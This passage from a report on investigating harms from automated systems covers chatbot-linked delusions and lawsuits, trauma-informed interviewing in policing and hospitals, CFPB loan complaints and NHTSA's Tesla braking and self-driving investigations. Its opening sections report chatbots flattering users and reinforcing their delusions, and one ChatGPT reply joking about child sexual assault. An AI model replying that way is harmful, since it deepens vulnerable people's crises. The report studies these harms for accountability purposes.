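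Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case also weakens the argument that only people with a known illness are at risk. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, in people with no earlier diagnosis, and it makes people sleep less and work intensely on projects. The man's heavy chatbot use could have been an early symptom of mania as well as a cause.

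More cases of this kind would not establish whether chatbots cause these harms. A counselor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said that "one or two or five cases" could not establish a direct link, but that the combination of AI, vulnerability and social stress needed close study. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Those notes record a suspicion, but usually not the conversation needed to check it.

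In DelusionEval, the share of delusional replies varied from 16 to 70 percent across models given the same user messages, as the table above shows. A user's illness therefore does not force a chatbot to agree with them. Brooks's recovery suggests that a different reply can also change what a person believes. Gemini's answer finally ended his delusion, though he had already begun to doubt it.

Different kinds of evidence would help to separate the causes:

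- **Earlier illness.** Medical records from before the heavy use began, compared with those of similar people who rarely used chatbots.
- **Heavy use.** The times of messages, which could show whether late nights came before the strange beliefs or after them, and a comparison with people who spent as many hours on a chatbot that challenged them.
- **The chatbot's replies.** Rates of crisis before and after a company changes its model, among people who keep using it for the same number of hours.

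A company could go further and give a randomly chosen group of users a safer version before everyone else. It would be unethical to give vulnerable people a more flattering version to see what happened. Current evidence makes it reasonable to believe that chatbots' replies contributed to some of these crises, but nobody yet knows how many.

### Lawsuits and control of the evidence

Some families and users have sued chatbot companies. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused dependency, delusions and suicide. Brooks was one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was working to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

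In December 2025, forty-two attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. Arizona has sued the company, accusing it of misleading residents about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Cases like these could change the product without harmed users having to sue, but users who want compensation may still need to bring their own claims.

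Anyone who sues will need evidence held partly by the user and partly by the company. The user may have saved the conversation. One bereaved parent told the FTC that, during a conversation about their son's death, ChatGPT admitted making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent was so disturbed that they deleted the app and every conversation, and kept only screenshots. People in distress often want to get rid of such material, so anyone helping them should offer to store a copy where they don't have to see it.

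The company knows which version of the model replied, what hidden instructions it had, and what it had stored about the user, none of which a transcript shows. Moore and colleagues could not tell which model nine of their 19 participants had used. DelusionEval suggests that missing instructions and memory may partly explain why GPT-4o behaved better in the test than in the original conversations. An expert who reran a claimant's chat for a court without this information could likewise make the product look safer than it was.

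A company may also have a record of what its staff noticed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If a reviewer or an automated filter flagged a user's messages before a crisis, the flag would be important evidence of what the company knew. The user's family would be unlikely to learn of it without a lawsuit or official investigation.

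Suing can also cause the affected person further harm. An earlier illness is an obvious defense, so claimants can expect questions about their medical history, and strangers may read their conversations with the chatbot, including any romance, sexual role-play or suicidal thoughts. Courts and lawyers can reduce this harm by limiting who sees the material and requesting only the parts relevant to the claim.

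Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized reports of harmful events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want the reports to include borderline cases, in which the conversation looked worrying but nobody reported harm. These cases could provide the comparison group that their study lacked. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research, but the logs had to come from harmed people and their families.

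## Trauma-informed investigation in policing and health care

Police officers and hospital investigators have long had to question distressed people about disputed events. In England, both have recently changed how they do this. Researchers have studied both reforms closely, and their findings can guide anyone who interviews a person harmed by a chatbot or an automated decision.

### Rape investigations before Operation Soteria

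The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, launched Operation Soteria in June 2021 to improve how police in England and Wales investigate rape. *Operation Soteria Bluestone Year One Report* (Stanko, 2022) describes how researchers from seven universities spent the first year studying records, watching interviews and shadowing officers in four police forces.

Officers put too much effort into testing the victim's credibility and too little into investigating the suspect. They doubted people who had mental health problems, had been drinking, did sex work or had reported a rape before, and often treated that doubt as a reason to stop investigating. In one case, officers interviewed a patient in a mental health unit in front of the staff member the patient had accused.

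Police officers also reviewed 215 closed cases for the researchers and found missed opportunities in 82 percent of them. In the three forces that had figures on this, investigators had checked the suspect's background in 39, 50 and 76 percent of cases. Yet in all four forces, more than half of the named suspects had come to police attention before. In one case, prosecutors said messages on the suspect's phone would be crucial, but nobody seized the phone.

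The forces chose the cases and aimed for a set mix of relationships and outcomes, so the 82 percent can't be generalized to all rape investigations. The evidence that digital inquiries focused on the victim is also mixed. Stanko reports that they often did, but in 168 cases officers had collected digital material from 46 suspects and only 32 victims. The bigger problem in these cases was that officers collected little digital material from either group.

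### What Soteria changed

Soteria's leaders turned the findings into a national model for investigating rape, and every force in England and Wales had started to adopt it by 2023. *Progress to introduce a national operating model for rape*, a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, lists the model's parts, which include focusing on the suspect, disrupting repeat offenders and treating victims fairly throughout the process.

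Investigators now start with what the suspect did before, during and after the alleged offense, including any manipulation or coercion. Interviewing changed mostly through training in how victims may respond to trauma. Forces made their own arrangements for contact with victims. West Midlands Police put an independent sexual violence adviser, a support worker not employed by the police, in a car that responds to reports of rape. In Avon and Somerset, a panel of police, prosecutors, an adviser and an academic reviews decisions to drop cases.

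Stanko, Crew and Laremore (2026), in *Operation Soteria*, report large changes since the period before the reform:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Adult rape cases referred to prosecutors | up 215% |
| Charges for adult rape | up 304% |
| Recorded adult rape offenses | up 49% |
| Share of adult rape cases that led to a charge | from 3.0% to 9.8% |

Charges rose much faster than recorded offenses, so extra reports alone cannot explain the increase. But the three helped lead the reform, and their figures only compare the periods before and after it. Every force adopted the model, so none was left for comparison. The three also give no conviction figures, which would help show whether the additional cases were strong enough to persuade a jury.

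Inspectors visited nine forces that had adopted the model early. According to HMICFRS's *Operation Soteria is creating a victim-centred culture, but system-wide change is needed*, officers called the program a "game-changer", but in nearly every force half of the rape investigation team was still in training. The campaign group End Violence Against Women pointed to a lack of progress on repeat offenders and wanted academics to keep scrutinizing the program, so that forces would not end up assessing themselves.

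*Operation Soteria Rape and sexual assault survivors' experience of the police* (Hohl, Pullerits and colleagues, 2024) presents an online survey of survivors. More than 3,000 people answered between July 2023 and June 2024, and their experiences were better than those in an earlier round, according to the Victims' Commissioner's *Operation Soteria*. Lacroix reports that some still had such bad experiences that they would never contact the police again, even if the violence was continuing. Because people chose whether to answer, the survey can't show how common these experiences are among all survivors, but it included people whose cases never led to a charge and whose experiences the charge rate doesn't capture.

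### Families in hospital investigations

An English hospital may investigate a serious incident to prevent a repeat, not to decide who should pay or be punished. Since 2022, a national framework has directed hospitals to involve the people affected. NHS England's *Engaging and involving patients, families and staff following a patient safety incident* (2022) makes an "engagement lead" responsible for contact with them. The lead may be the investigator or a family liaison officer. Families must receive clear information about the investigation's purpose and what to expect. If the hospital cannot meet their expectations, it must truthfully explain why (NHS England, 2022).

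The framework responded to what researchers call "compounded harm", the health-care version of secondary harm. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* (Ramsey, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interviews with 42 people, including 18 patients and relatives and 16 investigators. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before the new framework. Four members of the research team had been harmed in health care or had lost a relative to such harm.

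The team found that a hospital's response had hurt people further in six ways, by leaving them feeling powerless, inconsequential, manipulated, abandoned, dehumanized or disoriented. One investigator phoned a woman six or seven months after her partner's death. She had not known there was an investigation, and the investigator had to tell her that her concerns fell outside it.

Patients and relatives emphasized different harms than investigators did. Manipulation, such as half-truths or missing records, made up 29 percent of the passages the team labeled in interviews with patients and relatives, but only 8.5 percent in interviews with investigators. Investigators talked most about families' lack of power. The participants were volunteers, so the percentages do not show how common each harm is, but they suggest that an organization that asks only its own investigators how a case went will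 hear less about mistrust.

Some of the same researchers then helped design Learn Together, guidance for families and investigators, and tested it at four hospital organizations (trusts) and a national body that investigates maternity care. Ramsey, Waring and colleagues (2025), in *The Learn Together programme (part B)*, followed 29 investigations through 127 interviews. Investigators generally explained the process and asked families how they wanted to take part. Some families could also help decide what the investigation would cover, and some investigators visited families at home to hear their accounts.

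The five organizations handled draft reports very differently:

| Organization | When the family could see a draft |
|---|---|
| First physical health trust | Not normally; tried once, after executives had approved the report |
| Second physical health trust | After the clinical team had checked it and a committee had given permission |
| First mental health trust | After the clinical team had seen it |
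| Second mental health trust | After an internal quality group had approved it, but before final approval |
| National maternity body | After clinical advisers and the hospital had checked it |

In every case, staff or advisers saw the draft before the family did. Their review can catch clinical errors, but a family who sees a report only after executives have approved it has little chance of changing it. The researchers came to see sharing drafts as a sign of how seriously an organization took involvement.

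The guidance helped investigators involve families more systematically, but investigators at the trusts often had to track down contact details themselves and decide alone whether a call might retraumatize someone. The national body had better resources and procedures, but because it was independent, it did less to repair the family's relationship with the hospital. An AI company investigating its own chatbot is in the position of a trust, and a regulator is closer to the national body.

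Most of this evidence comes from investigators. The researchers interviewed patients or relatives in only nine of the 29 investigations and had no comparison group of investigations without the guidance, so they could not measure whether involving families made the findings more accurate. *Patient and Family Involvement in Serious Incident Investigations* (Ramsey, McHugh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of 27 papers, found that most patients and families valued being involved. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the health service, wants closer monitoring of the new framework because it gives trusts more freedom to decide whether to investigate.

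### How to ask

Even a sensitive investigator can damage an account by asking bad questions. Police have often interrupted witnesses and asked many closed questions, which invite short answers. In the 1980s, the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview as an alternative. The interviewer asks for everything the person remembers, listens without interrupting, and only then asks about details, mostly with open questions such as "What happened next?" The person may close their eyes, think back to what they saw and felt, draw a sketch, or tell the story out of order.

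*Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault* (Fisher, Hopper and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the cognitive interview for people who have been through trauma. The interviewer explains the process, asks whether the person still wants to take part, and lets them decide when to take a break or stop. The first request is "Tell me everything you are able to remember about the event". Later prompts begin with "what if any", as in "What if any sounds are you able to recall?", so that the person does not feel obliged to answer.

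The original technique has strong evidence behind it. In roughly 120 to 140 laboratory experiments over 35 years, it almost always produced more information than an ordinary interview, and the information was about equally accurate. Typically, the participants were students who had watched a film of a crime. Field studies with real victims and witnesses point the same way:

- In Miami, robbery detectives trained in the technique collected 50 to 60 percent more information than before training or than untrained colleagues. Other witnesses corroborated 94.5 percent of the details after training and 93 percent before it.
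- In England, police trained in the technique asked more open questions and collected more details, while officers in a control group did not improve.
- In Israel, 60 victims and witnesses of terrorist attacks gave a second interview. Those who had a cognitive interview added an average of 42 new details, compared with 12 for those who had another standard interview. Senior investigators who did not know which method had produced the details also rated those from the cognitive interviews as more useful.

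Accuracy in the laboratory studies ranged from about 75 to 100 percent, so some details were wrong. A cognitive interview can produce more errors in total than an ordinary one because it yields more details. For example, if 85 percent of details are correct in both, an ordinary interview that yields 40 details contains six errors, and a cognitive interview that yields 60 contains nine. The investigator still has to check each detail. Corroboration in the field studies does not prove that a detail is correct, because two witnesses can make the same mistake.

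The version adapted for trauma has much less evidence behind it. Fisher and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of the original technique, support it with their experience as trainers and a preliminary survey of the police officers they trained. They also changed an instruction in a way that could affect accuracy. Instead of telling people not to guess, as in the original technique, interviewers ask them to report things they are unsure of and to say that they are unsure. This may bring out a useful clue from someone who would otherwise stay silent, but studies of the original technique can't be used to estimate how many errors the change adds. Interviewers who use the adapted version should record which details the person was unsure of.

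According to *Effects of the narrative elaboration technique and open-ended rapport*, children also recall events more accurately when they answer open questions freely, but those aged six or under tend to give few details and are especially vulnerable to suggestion. An interviewer who suggests the missing details may end up recording their own theory of what happened.

### When to interview again

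In the Israeli study, 58 of the 60 people remembered something new in their second interview. A planned second interview with a better method can therefore be worthwhile, despite the common advice that a harmed person should have to tell their story only once. But when each new official asks someone to start from the beginning, it is usually to make up for poor record-keeping. The first interviewer should record the interview and, with permission, share the recording with anyone else who needs it, so that later interviews can cover only what is missing.

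The Murad Code, a voluntary code of conduct released in April 2022, sets minimum standards for collecting and using information from survivors of systematic and conflict-related sexual violence. It applies to journalists and researchers as well as investigators. The Murad Code project warns that even well-intentioned people can add to survivors' harm and damage their chances of justice if they collect information badly. Survivors who lose trust may also stop cooperating, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

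Because the Code covers the use of information as well as its collection, agreeing to an interview should not count as agreeing to publication. An investigator who could get the answer from a document or an earlier recording has little reason to risk another interview. Since the account may be used long after the interview, the survivor needs a way to find out how it was used. A refused loan is far less serious than wartime rape, but the loan applicant can also lose control of private information.

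### What trauma does to memory

The case for open questions does not depend on any particular theory of trauma. Some training for investigators also teaches that a traumatized person's account will be fragmented but accurate. Experts disagree about this. The law review article *Trauma and Memory* explains that some experts believe supportive questioning can retrieve traumatic memories accurately, while others doubt both the process and its results.

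Both sides accept that strong emotion tends to narrow attention. A robbery victim who stares at a gun may remember the gun well and the robber's face badly. In *Myths of trauma memory*, Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024) dispute the further claim that memories of whatever the person did notice must be accurate. They argue that people mostly store their interpretation of what they noticed, and that strong emotion can distort that interpretation. If someone misunderstood an event when it happened, a vivid memory may preserve the misunderstanding.

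It is also hard to predict what a frightened person will notice. Fisher and colleagues describe a woman who looked at a light across the room while a man raped her. She could not recall his face, except for a menacing look in his eyes. An officer who expected a full description might have disbelieved her. But people who are lying, drunk or nervous can also give patchy accounts, so the gaps do not prove that she was telling the truth. An investigator should ask about gaps gently and check other sources.

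Researchers have not settled how much interviewers should ask about feelings and physical sensations. In *Title IX and "Trauma-Focused" Investigations*, the psychologists Davis and Loftus (2019) reviewed an interview method that emphasizes such questions and found little fault with the procedure itself, which borrows heavily from the cognitive interview. But by 2024, Davis and colleagues were warning that some of these methods might encourage false memories by bringing certain ideas to mind just before the person tries to remember. It is safer to let people give an account in their own words first and ask about sensations afterward.

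### Does sympathy make investigators biased?

Davis and Loftus wrote about sexual misconduct cases at American universities, some of which had trained investigators to "start by believing" the person who complained. They accept that rape victims have faced extraordinary disbelief, but worry that training can replace that bias with the opposite one. An investigator who has learned that trauma scrambles memory and that attackers stay calm sees a confused account as evidence of trauma when it comes from the accuser and as deception when it comes from the accused. But an innocent person may also be shocked by the accusation and struggle to remember.

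The objection is right about how investigators should judge evidence. Nobody should assume before an investigation that the accusation is true, and a theory that counts both clear and muddled accounts as signs of truth cannot help investigators tell true accounts from false ones. Parts of Soteria also risk assuming that the accusation is true. Its researchers advised officers to watch for suspects who try to manipulate them, which is sensible with a guilty suspect but could make an innocent suspect's friendliness look sinister.

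The objection is much weaker against kind treatment and open questions. Letting someone take a break does not commit the investigator to believing them, and letting them tell the story in their own words gives the investigator more facts to test. The police before Soteria were not impartial either. When officers decided early that a victim was not credible, they missed evidence that could have confirmed or disproved the accusation, such as data on the suspect's phone.

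Investigators can protect both sides by interviewing the accused as patiently as the harmed person and with the same open questions. Someone other than the interviewer should support the harmed person, and someone who did not conduct the investigation should decide the outcome. The health framework similarly covers hospital staff as well as patients and families. In an AI case, the company should be able to produce its logs and challenge the harmed person's account, but not to question that person without limits.

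### An illustrative interview plan

The following plan is an untested illustration for two kinds of AI harm. It assumes an independent investigator and an adult who is well enough to talk. Someone still in a mental health crisis needs care first, and the interview can wait if the evidence is safe.

The investigator starts by explaining who they work for and what they can and cannot do. For example, they cannot order compensation. They ask for separate permission to hold the interview, copy private records, approach the company, and share anything with researchers or the public, so the person can agree to some of these and refuse others. A relative can describe what they saw, but cannot give permission on behalf of an adult who is able to decide for themselves.

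| | Person harmed by a chatbot | Person refused a loan by an automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | The complete conversation with dates and times, saved memories, settings and screenshots. Ask the company to keep its logs and a record of which model replied. | The application, refusal letter and reference number. Ask the lender to keep the score, the data behind it and a record of which version of the system was used. |
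| Ask about | What the conversation leaves out, such as sleep, spending, medication, relationships and when doubts began. | What reason the lender gave, what information about the applicant might be wrong, and what the refusal led to. |
| Do not ask twice | What the chatbot wrote, once the log is safe, or distressing details that are already on record. | Facts already in the application, or proof of a refusal that the lender confirms. |

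The interview begins with the person describing what happened in their own words, before anyone opens the chat log or the file. Reading the log first could replace their memory of what they believed at the time with what they think of it now. The investigator then asks open questions about the gaps and, if the person agrees, goes through only the relevant parts of the record with them. If memory and record differ, the investigator notes both and looks for an explanation. The loan applicant should not have to explain how the scoring system worked.

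An early written account may help if the interview is delayed. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* found that witnesses remembered events better in later interviews if a chatbot had first taken their account. For someone recovering from a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, a plain form or a human interviewer would be safer.

Before leaving, the investigator gives the person a contact name and a date for the next update, and gets in touch on that date even if there is no news. Under this plan, the Spanish mother who complained to the AEPD about the fake nude of her daughter would have heard when the agency identified the sender and when it searched for the picture. She would also have seen the parts of the draft decision that described her daughter's case while the agency could still correct them. From the final report, she would have learned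 what the investigators found, what they could not establish and why, and what would happen to her daughter's information.

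## Consumer complaints about loans and cars

No agency could hold a long interview with everyone who complains about a lender or a car. Two US agencies accept complaints from anyone but handle them differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders and credit reporting companies, sends each complaint to the company and asks for a reply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, compares complaints about the same model to look for a defect. The difference matters for AI because one scoring system or version of driving software can fail many people in the same way.

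### What happens to a complaint about a loan

If the refused loan applicant described earlier complains to the CFPB, the bureau first decides where the complaint belongs. In 2025, it sent 90 percent of complaints to companies, referred 3 percent to other regulators and found 7 percent not actionable, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Nearly all the complaints sent to companies reached them within a day. The lender then has 15 days to reply, or up to 60 if it first explains the delay. It closes the complaint by reporting that it paid money, gave some other relief (such as correcting a record), or only gave an explanation.

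| Complaints in 2025 about | Money | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | under 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit cards | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Mortgages | 2% | 3% | 91% |
| Personal loans | 3% | 4% | 86% |

The Spanish mother waited two years for the AEPD's decision, whereas companies replied on time to 99.6 percent of complaints. But the loan applicant would most likely receive only an explanation.

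That explanation would not settle whether the refusal was fair. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026), the CFPB confirms that the person has a relationship with the company but does not check whether the allegations are accurate. The bureau does review whether companies reply fully and choose the right category. Their most common categorization mistake is reporting only an explanation when the person did get relief, so the table may slightly understate how much complaining helps.

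The bureau sorts complaints by financial product, not by whether an algorithm made the decision, and applicants who don't know about the algorithm can't mention it. If the same faulty scoring system refused a thousand people, each could therefore receive a separate explanation, and someone would have to examine the lender to find the fault.

### Six million complaints and a smaller agency

The CFPB can examine companies and take them to court, but it now does much less of both. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case under its new priorities, whereas in the past it started between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau told the auditors that the changes would reduce the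 burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its powers. Its staff shrank by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026, and a plan to cut 67 percent of the workforce is being fought in court.

Complaints to the CFPB rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit reporting made up 88 percent of the 2025 total, leaving about 830,000 complaints on all other subjects. The complaint system has kept running despite a stop-work order and a backlog of 16,000 complaints reported in WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

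Many of the new complaints may not come from people acting on their own. The bureau says credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed from their credit reports, misuse the system. When it changed its complaint portal in June 2026, it also blamed social media influencers, as Berry reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026).

Credit reporting companies use software to reject batches of complaints that share the same phrases. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB has acknowledged that the companies must also work out how to respond when people draft complaints with ChatGPT. A chatbot can word every complaint differently, which makes a mass campaign harder to detect, but it can also help someone who has found a real error and struggles to write about it. A company therefore can't tell from identical or varied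 wording whether a reported error exists.

Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national credit reporting company accounted for more than 90 percent of them. Either that company received nearly all the fraudulent complaints, or it labels complaints fraudulent much more readily than its competitors do. The CFPB leaves complaints out of its public database when companies close them on suspicion of fraud.

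Consumer advocates object to making people contact a credit reporting company before they complain to the CFPB. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, called this "an effort to stifle complaints". People reported that they had already tried the company in 88 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2025, although the companies' own figures differ.

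In August 2026, the CFPB said it would stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words because they were one-sided, according to Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026). It is also ending its data visualizations, and advocates quoted in Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* warn that patterns of misconduct will be harder to see. The complaints are one-sided, but the CFPB could have addressed that by publishing the company's reply beside each one. Losing the narratives is especially serious for AI harms, because a consumer's account of an application refused within two seconds might reveal a new kind of failure that a category such as "personal loan" cannot.

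### Sudden braking in Teslas

In late 2021, NHTSA noticed a growing number of complaints from owners of new Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. When the driver-assistance system was controlling the speed on a highway, the car would suddenly brake even though the road ahead was clear. Owners called this "phantom braking", and it often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. The car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator.

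NHTSA opened an investigation on February 16, 2022. Its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), counts 354 complaints in nine months and estimates that 416,000 cars could be affected. (The closing document lists 314 complaints and does not explain the difference.) By May 4, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla to demand information, it had 758 complaints.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, after more than four years. It covers 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. Tesla had received 25,731 reports. Without duplicates, the complaints and reports totaled 25,900, so the agency had received only about 4.6 percent of them directly.

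These figures count incidents, not people. The document also mentions 3,547 different cars, but it is unclear which reports this number covers. If it covers all of them, there were about seven reports per car, and as many as a third of the owners who complained to anyone may have complained to NHTSA. Either way, the agency learned much more about the scale of the problem by asking Tesla than from the complaints owners sent it.

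NHTSA found that some of the sudden braking was consistent with Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates meant to reduce sudden braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The first update came out in the same month the investigation began, so it is unclear whether the investigation, complaints made directly to Tesla or both prompted the fix.

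The agency closed the case without a recall. It had found no crashes and judged the hazard low, but it said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The owners were right about what their cars had done, and the company's records supported them, but the agency did not officially find that this behavior was a defect.

### Owners' complaints and mandatory crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver-assistance or automated driving systems were in use. Two newer investigations of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, relied on these reports to different degrees.

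| Investigation | Incidents reported by owners | Incidents from other sources | Crashes | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 1,182 | 25,731 | 0 | Closed without a recall, June 2026 |
| Breaking traffic laws (figures at opening) | 44 | 14 | 14 | Demand for information, December 2025 |
| Crashes in poor visibility | 0 | 9 | 9 | Moved to a deeper analysis, March 2026 |

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars after allegations that some had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Owners reported 44 of the 58 incidents but only three of the 14 crashes. The other 11 crashes came from mandatory reports and news stories. Eighteen complaints and one news story described cars failing to obey red lights, and six mandatory reports described crashes after a car had driven through one.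 Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault that any one driver might have thought was a fluke. Tesla has since taken action there.

The visibility investigation did not use owners' complaints. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare or airborne matter such as dust impaired the cameras. The software failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. Like the loan applicant, a driver who gets through the glare safely may never know that the system failed, and so has nothing to report.

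The investigation with no complaints from owners has gone further than the one with more than a thousand because people were hurt in the cases it covers. It is now a deeper analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

Mandatory reports also have gaps. In 2025, NHTSA began auditing Tesla's reporting after finding numerous crashes that the company had reported several months late or more, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In the visibility case, the agency believes that limits in how Tesla recorded and labeled its data could have led to under-reporting. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the reports for July 2026, four of them fatal, none of which the public had connected to the software. The published reports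 are also redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn from them, as Hill and Parkinson note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). Anyone can read the owners' complaints on NHTSA's website.

People who don't own the car can also petition the regulator. In September 2026, someone asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis, alleging that they drove too fast in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later and must now grant or deny the petition (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Like the schoolgirl in the fake nude, a parent outside a school has never bought or used the product, but the parent can still ask the regulator to examine the product as a whole.

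### From many complaints to one finding

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one bad experience may not reveal a fault in a system, but many similar ones may. Cars suit this kind of reporting. Each has an identification number and a known software version, and the driver can usually see that the road was empty or the light was red. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a fault in one is likely to exist in the others.

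NHTSA can also compel the manufacturer to provide information that owners cannot get. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which NHTSA sent in the traffic law investigation after complaints had risen to 62, asks Tesla for the complaints it has received, its lawsuits, and the video and vehicle logs for each incident. Tesla must say what the software detected and whether it warned the driver, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must also state how many miles the cars traveled with the software on and off, which the agency needs to calculate the rate of incidents per mile. Tesla must also say whether it plans a recall and, if not, why.

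In a recall, the manufacturer repairs the defect for free, including for owners who never complained. The last time NHTSA moved a Tesla investigation to the deeper stage, it led to two recalls with software updates for every model Tesla then sold in the United States, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026).

A faulty loan-scoring model, like faulty driving software, can affect many people, because the lender uses the same model to score every applicant. But applicants have different finances, some refusals are correct, and no applicant can see whether the lender approved someone similar. The CFPB would have to examine the lender's files to find the evidence. Instead, complaints go to the lender one at a time, and any relief goes only to the person who complained. FTC complaints about chatbots do even less for the individual, since nobody has to reply.

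The CFPB's approach is better for some problems. A person with someone else's debt on their credit report needs that entry corrected, and would gain little from an official finding four years later. In its braking investigation, NHTSA ordered nothing for any of the owners who had complained. An agency for AI harms would need both to get each person an answer within weeks and to keep the complaints together so that someone can search them for a common cause.

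### Who complains

Most harmed people never contact a regulator. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45 percent of cases. About 30 percent complained to the seller or manufacturer, and 12 percent to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3 percent complained to any government body, and fewer than 1 percent to a state or federal one. In total, 4.8 percent complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which is a private organization.

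The victims in these surveys could recognize that they had paid for something and been cheated. The complaint rate is probably lower for harms that people cannot recognize, such as an unfair credit score. Companies heard from about ten times as many victims as the government did, which suggests that investigators should look first at the complaints companies received.

Complaint rates varied widely with the type of fraud. About 20 percent of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with under 1 percent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. More educated people were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to complain than others, although the differences across racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall.

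Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* uses official records rather than people's memories to compare known victims with the people who complained in nine law enforcement cases. In some scams that cost each victim less than $100 on average, only about 1 in 2,500 victims complained. In scams with much larger losses, the rate was closer to 1 in 10.

Complaints still contain information about wrongdoing. Raval found in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* that areas with more victims also had more complaints, even though victims far outnumbered complaints in every case examined. But the authorities had already pursued all of these companies, so the finding does not show how often a company with many complaints is innocent. Complaints to the CFPB and the FTC also had different demographic patterns, so one agency's complaint rates may be a poor guide to another's.

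### The arithmetic of under-reporting

Suppose a product harms 10,000 people and 5 percent of them complain, so the regulator receives 500 complaints. If the regulator knows the complaint rate, it can multiply by 20 to get the number of people harmed. If that number doubles while the rate stays at 5 percent, complaints also double, so they show the trend in harm correctly even if nobody knows the rate.

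A low complaint rate is more likely to leave a regulator unaware of a harm when few people suffer it. If 20 people are harmed and each has a 5 percent chance of complaining, the chance that nobody complains is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. The harm would have to affect 59 people for the regulator to have a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one complaint.

Unequal rates are worse, because they can reverse the result. Imagine a lender whose scoring system wrongly refuses three times as many people in one group as in another:

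| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 200 | 600 |
| Complaints if 5% of each group complain | 10 | 30 |
| Complaints if 14% of A and 2% of B complain | 28 | 12 |

In both scenarios, 5 percent of the 800 harmed people complain, so the regulator receives 40 complaints. The complaints correctly show three times as much harm in group B when the two groups complain at equal rates, but group A appears to be the main victim in the scenario with unequal rates. Multiplying both groups' counts by 20 would still leave group A's higher. Statistical tests on reports cannot correct this either without outside information about who complains.

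Real complaint rates can differ by more than they do in this example. At the rates in Anderson's surveys, 100 complaints about debt-relief fraud would imply about 500 victims, while 100 complaints about a weight-loss product would imply more than 10,000. An agency that assigned investigators by complaint counts would therefore favor debt relief relative to its number of victims.

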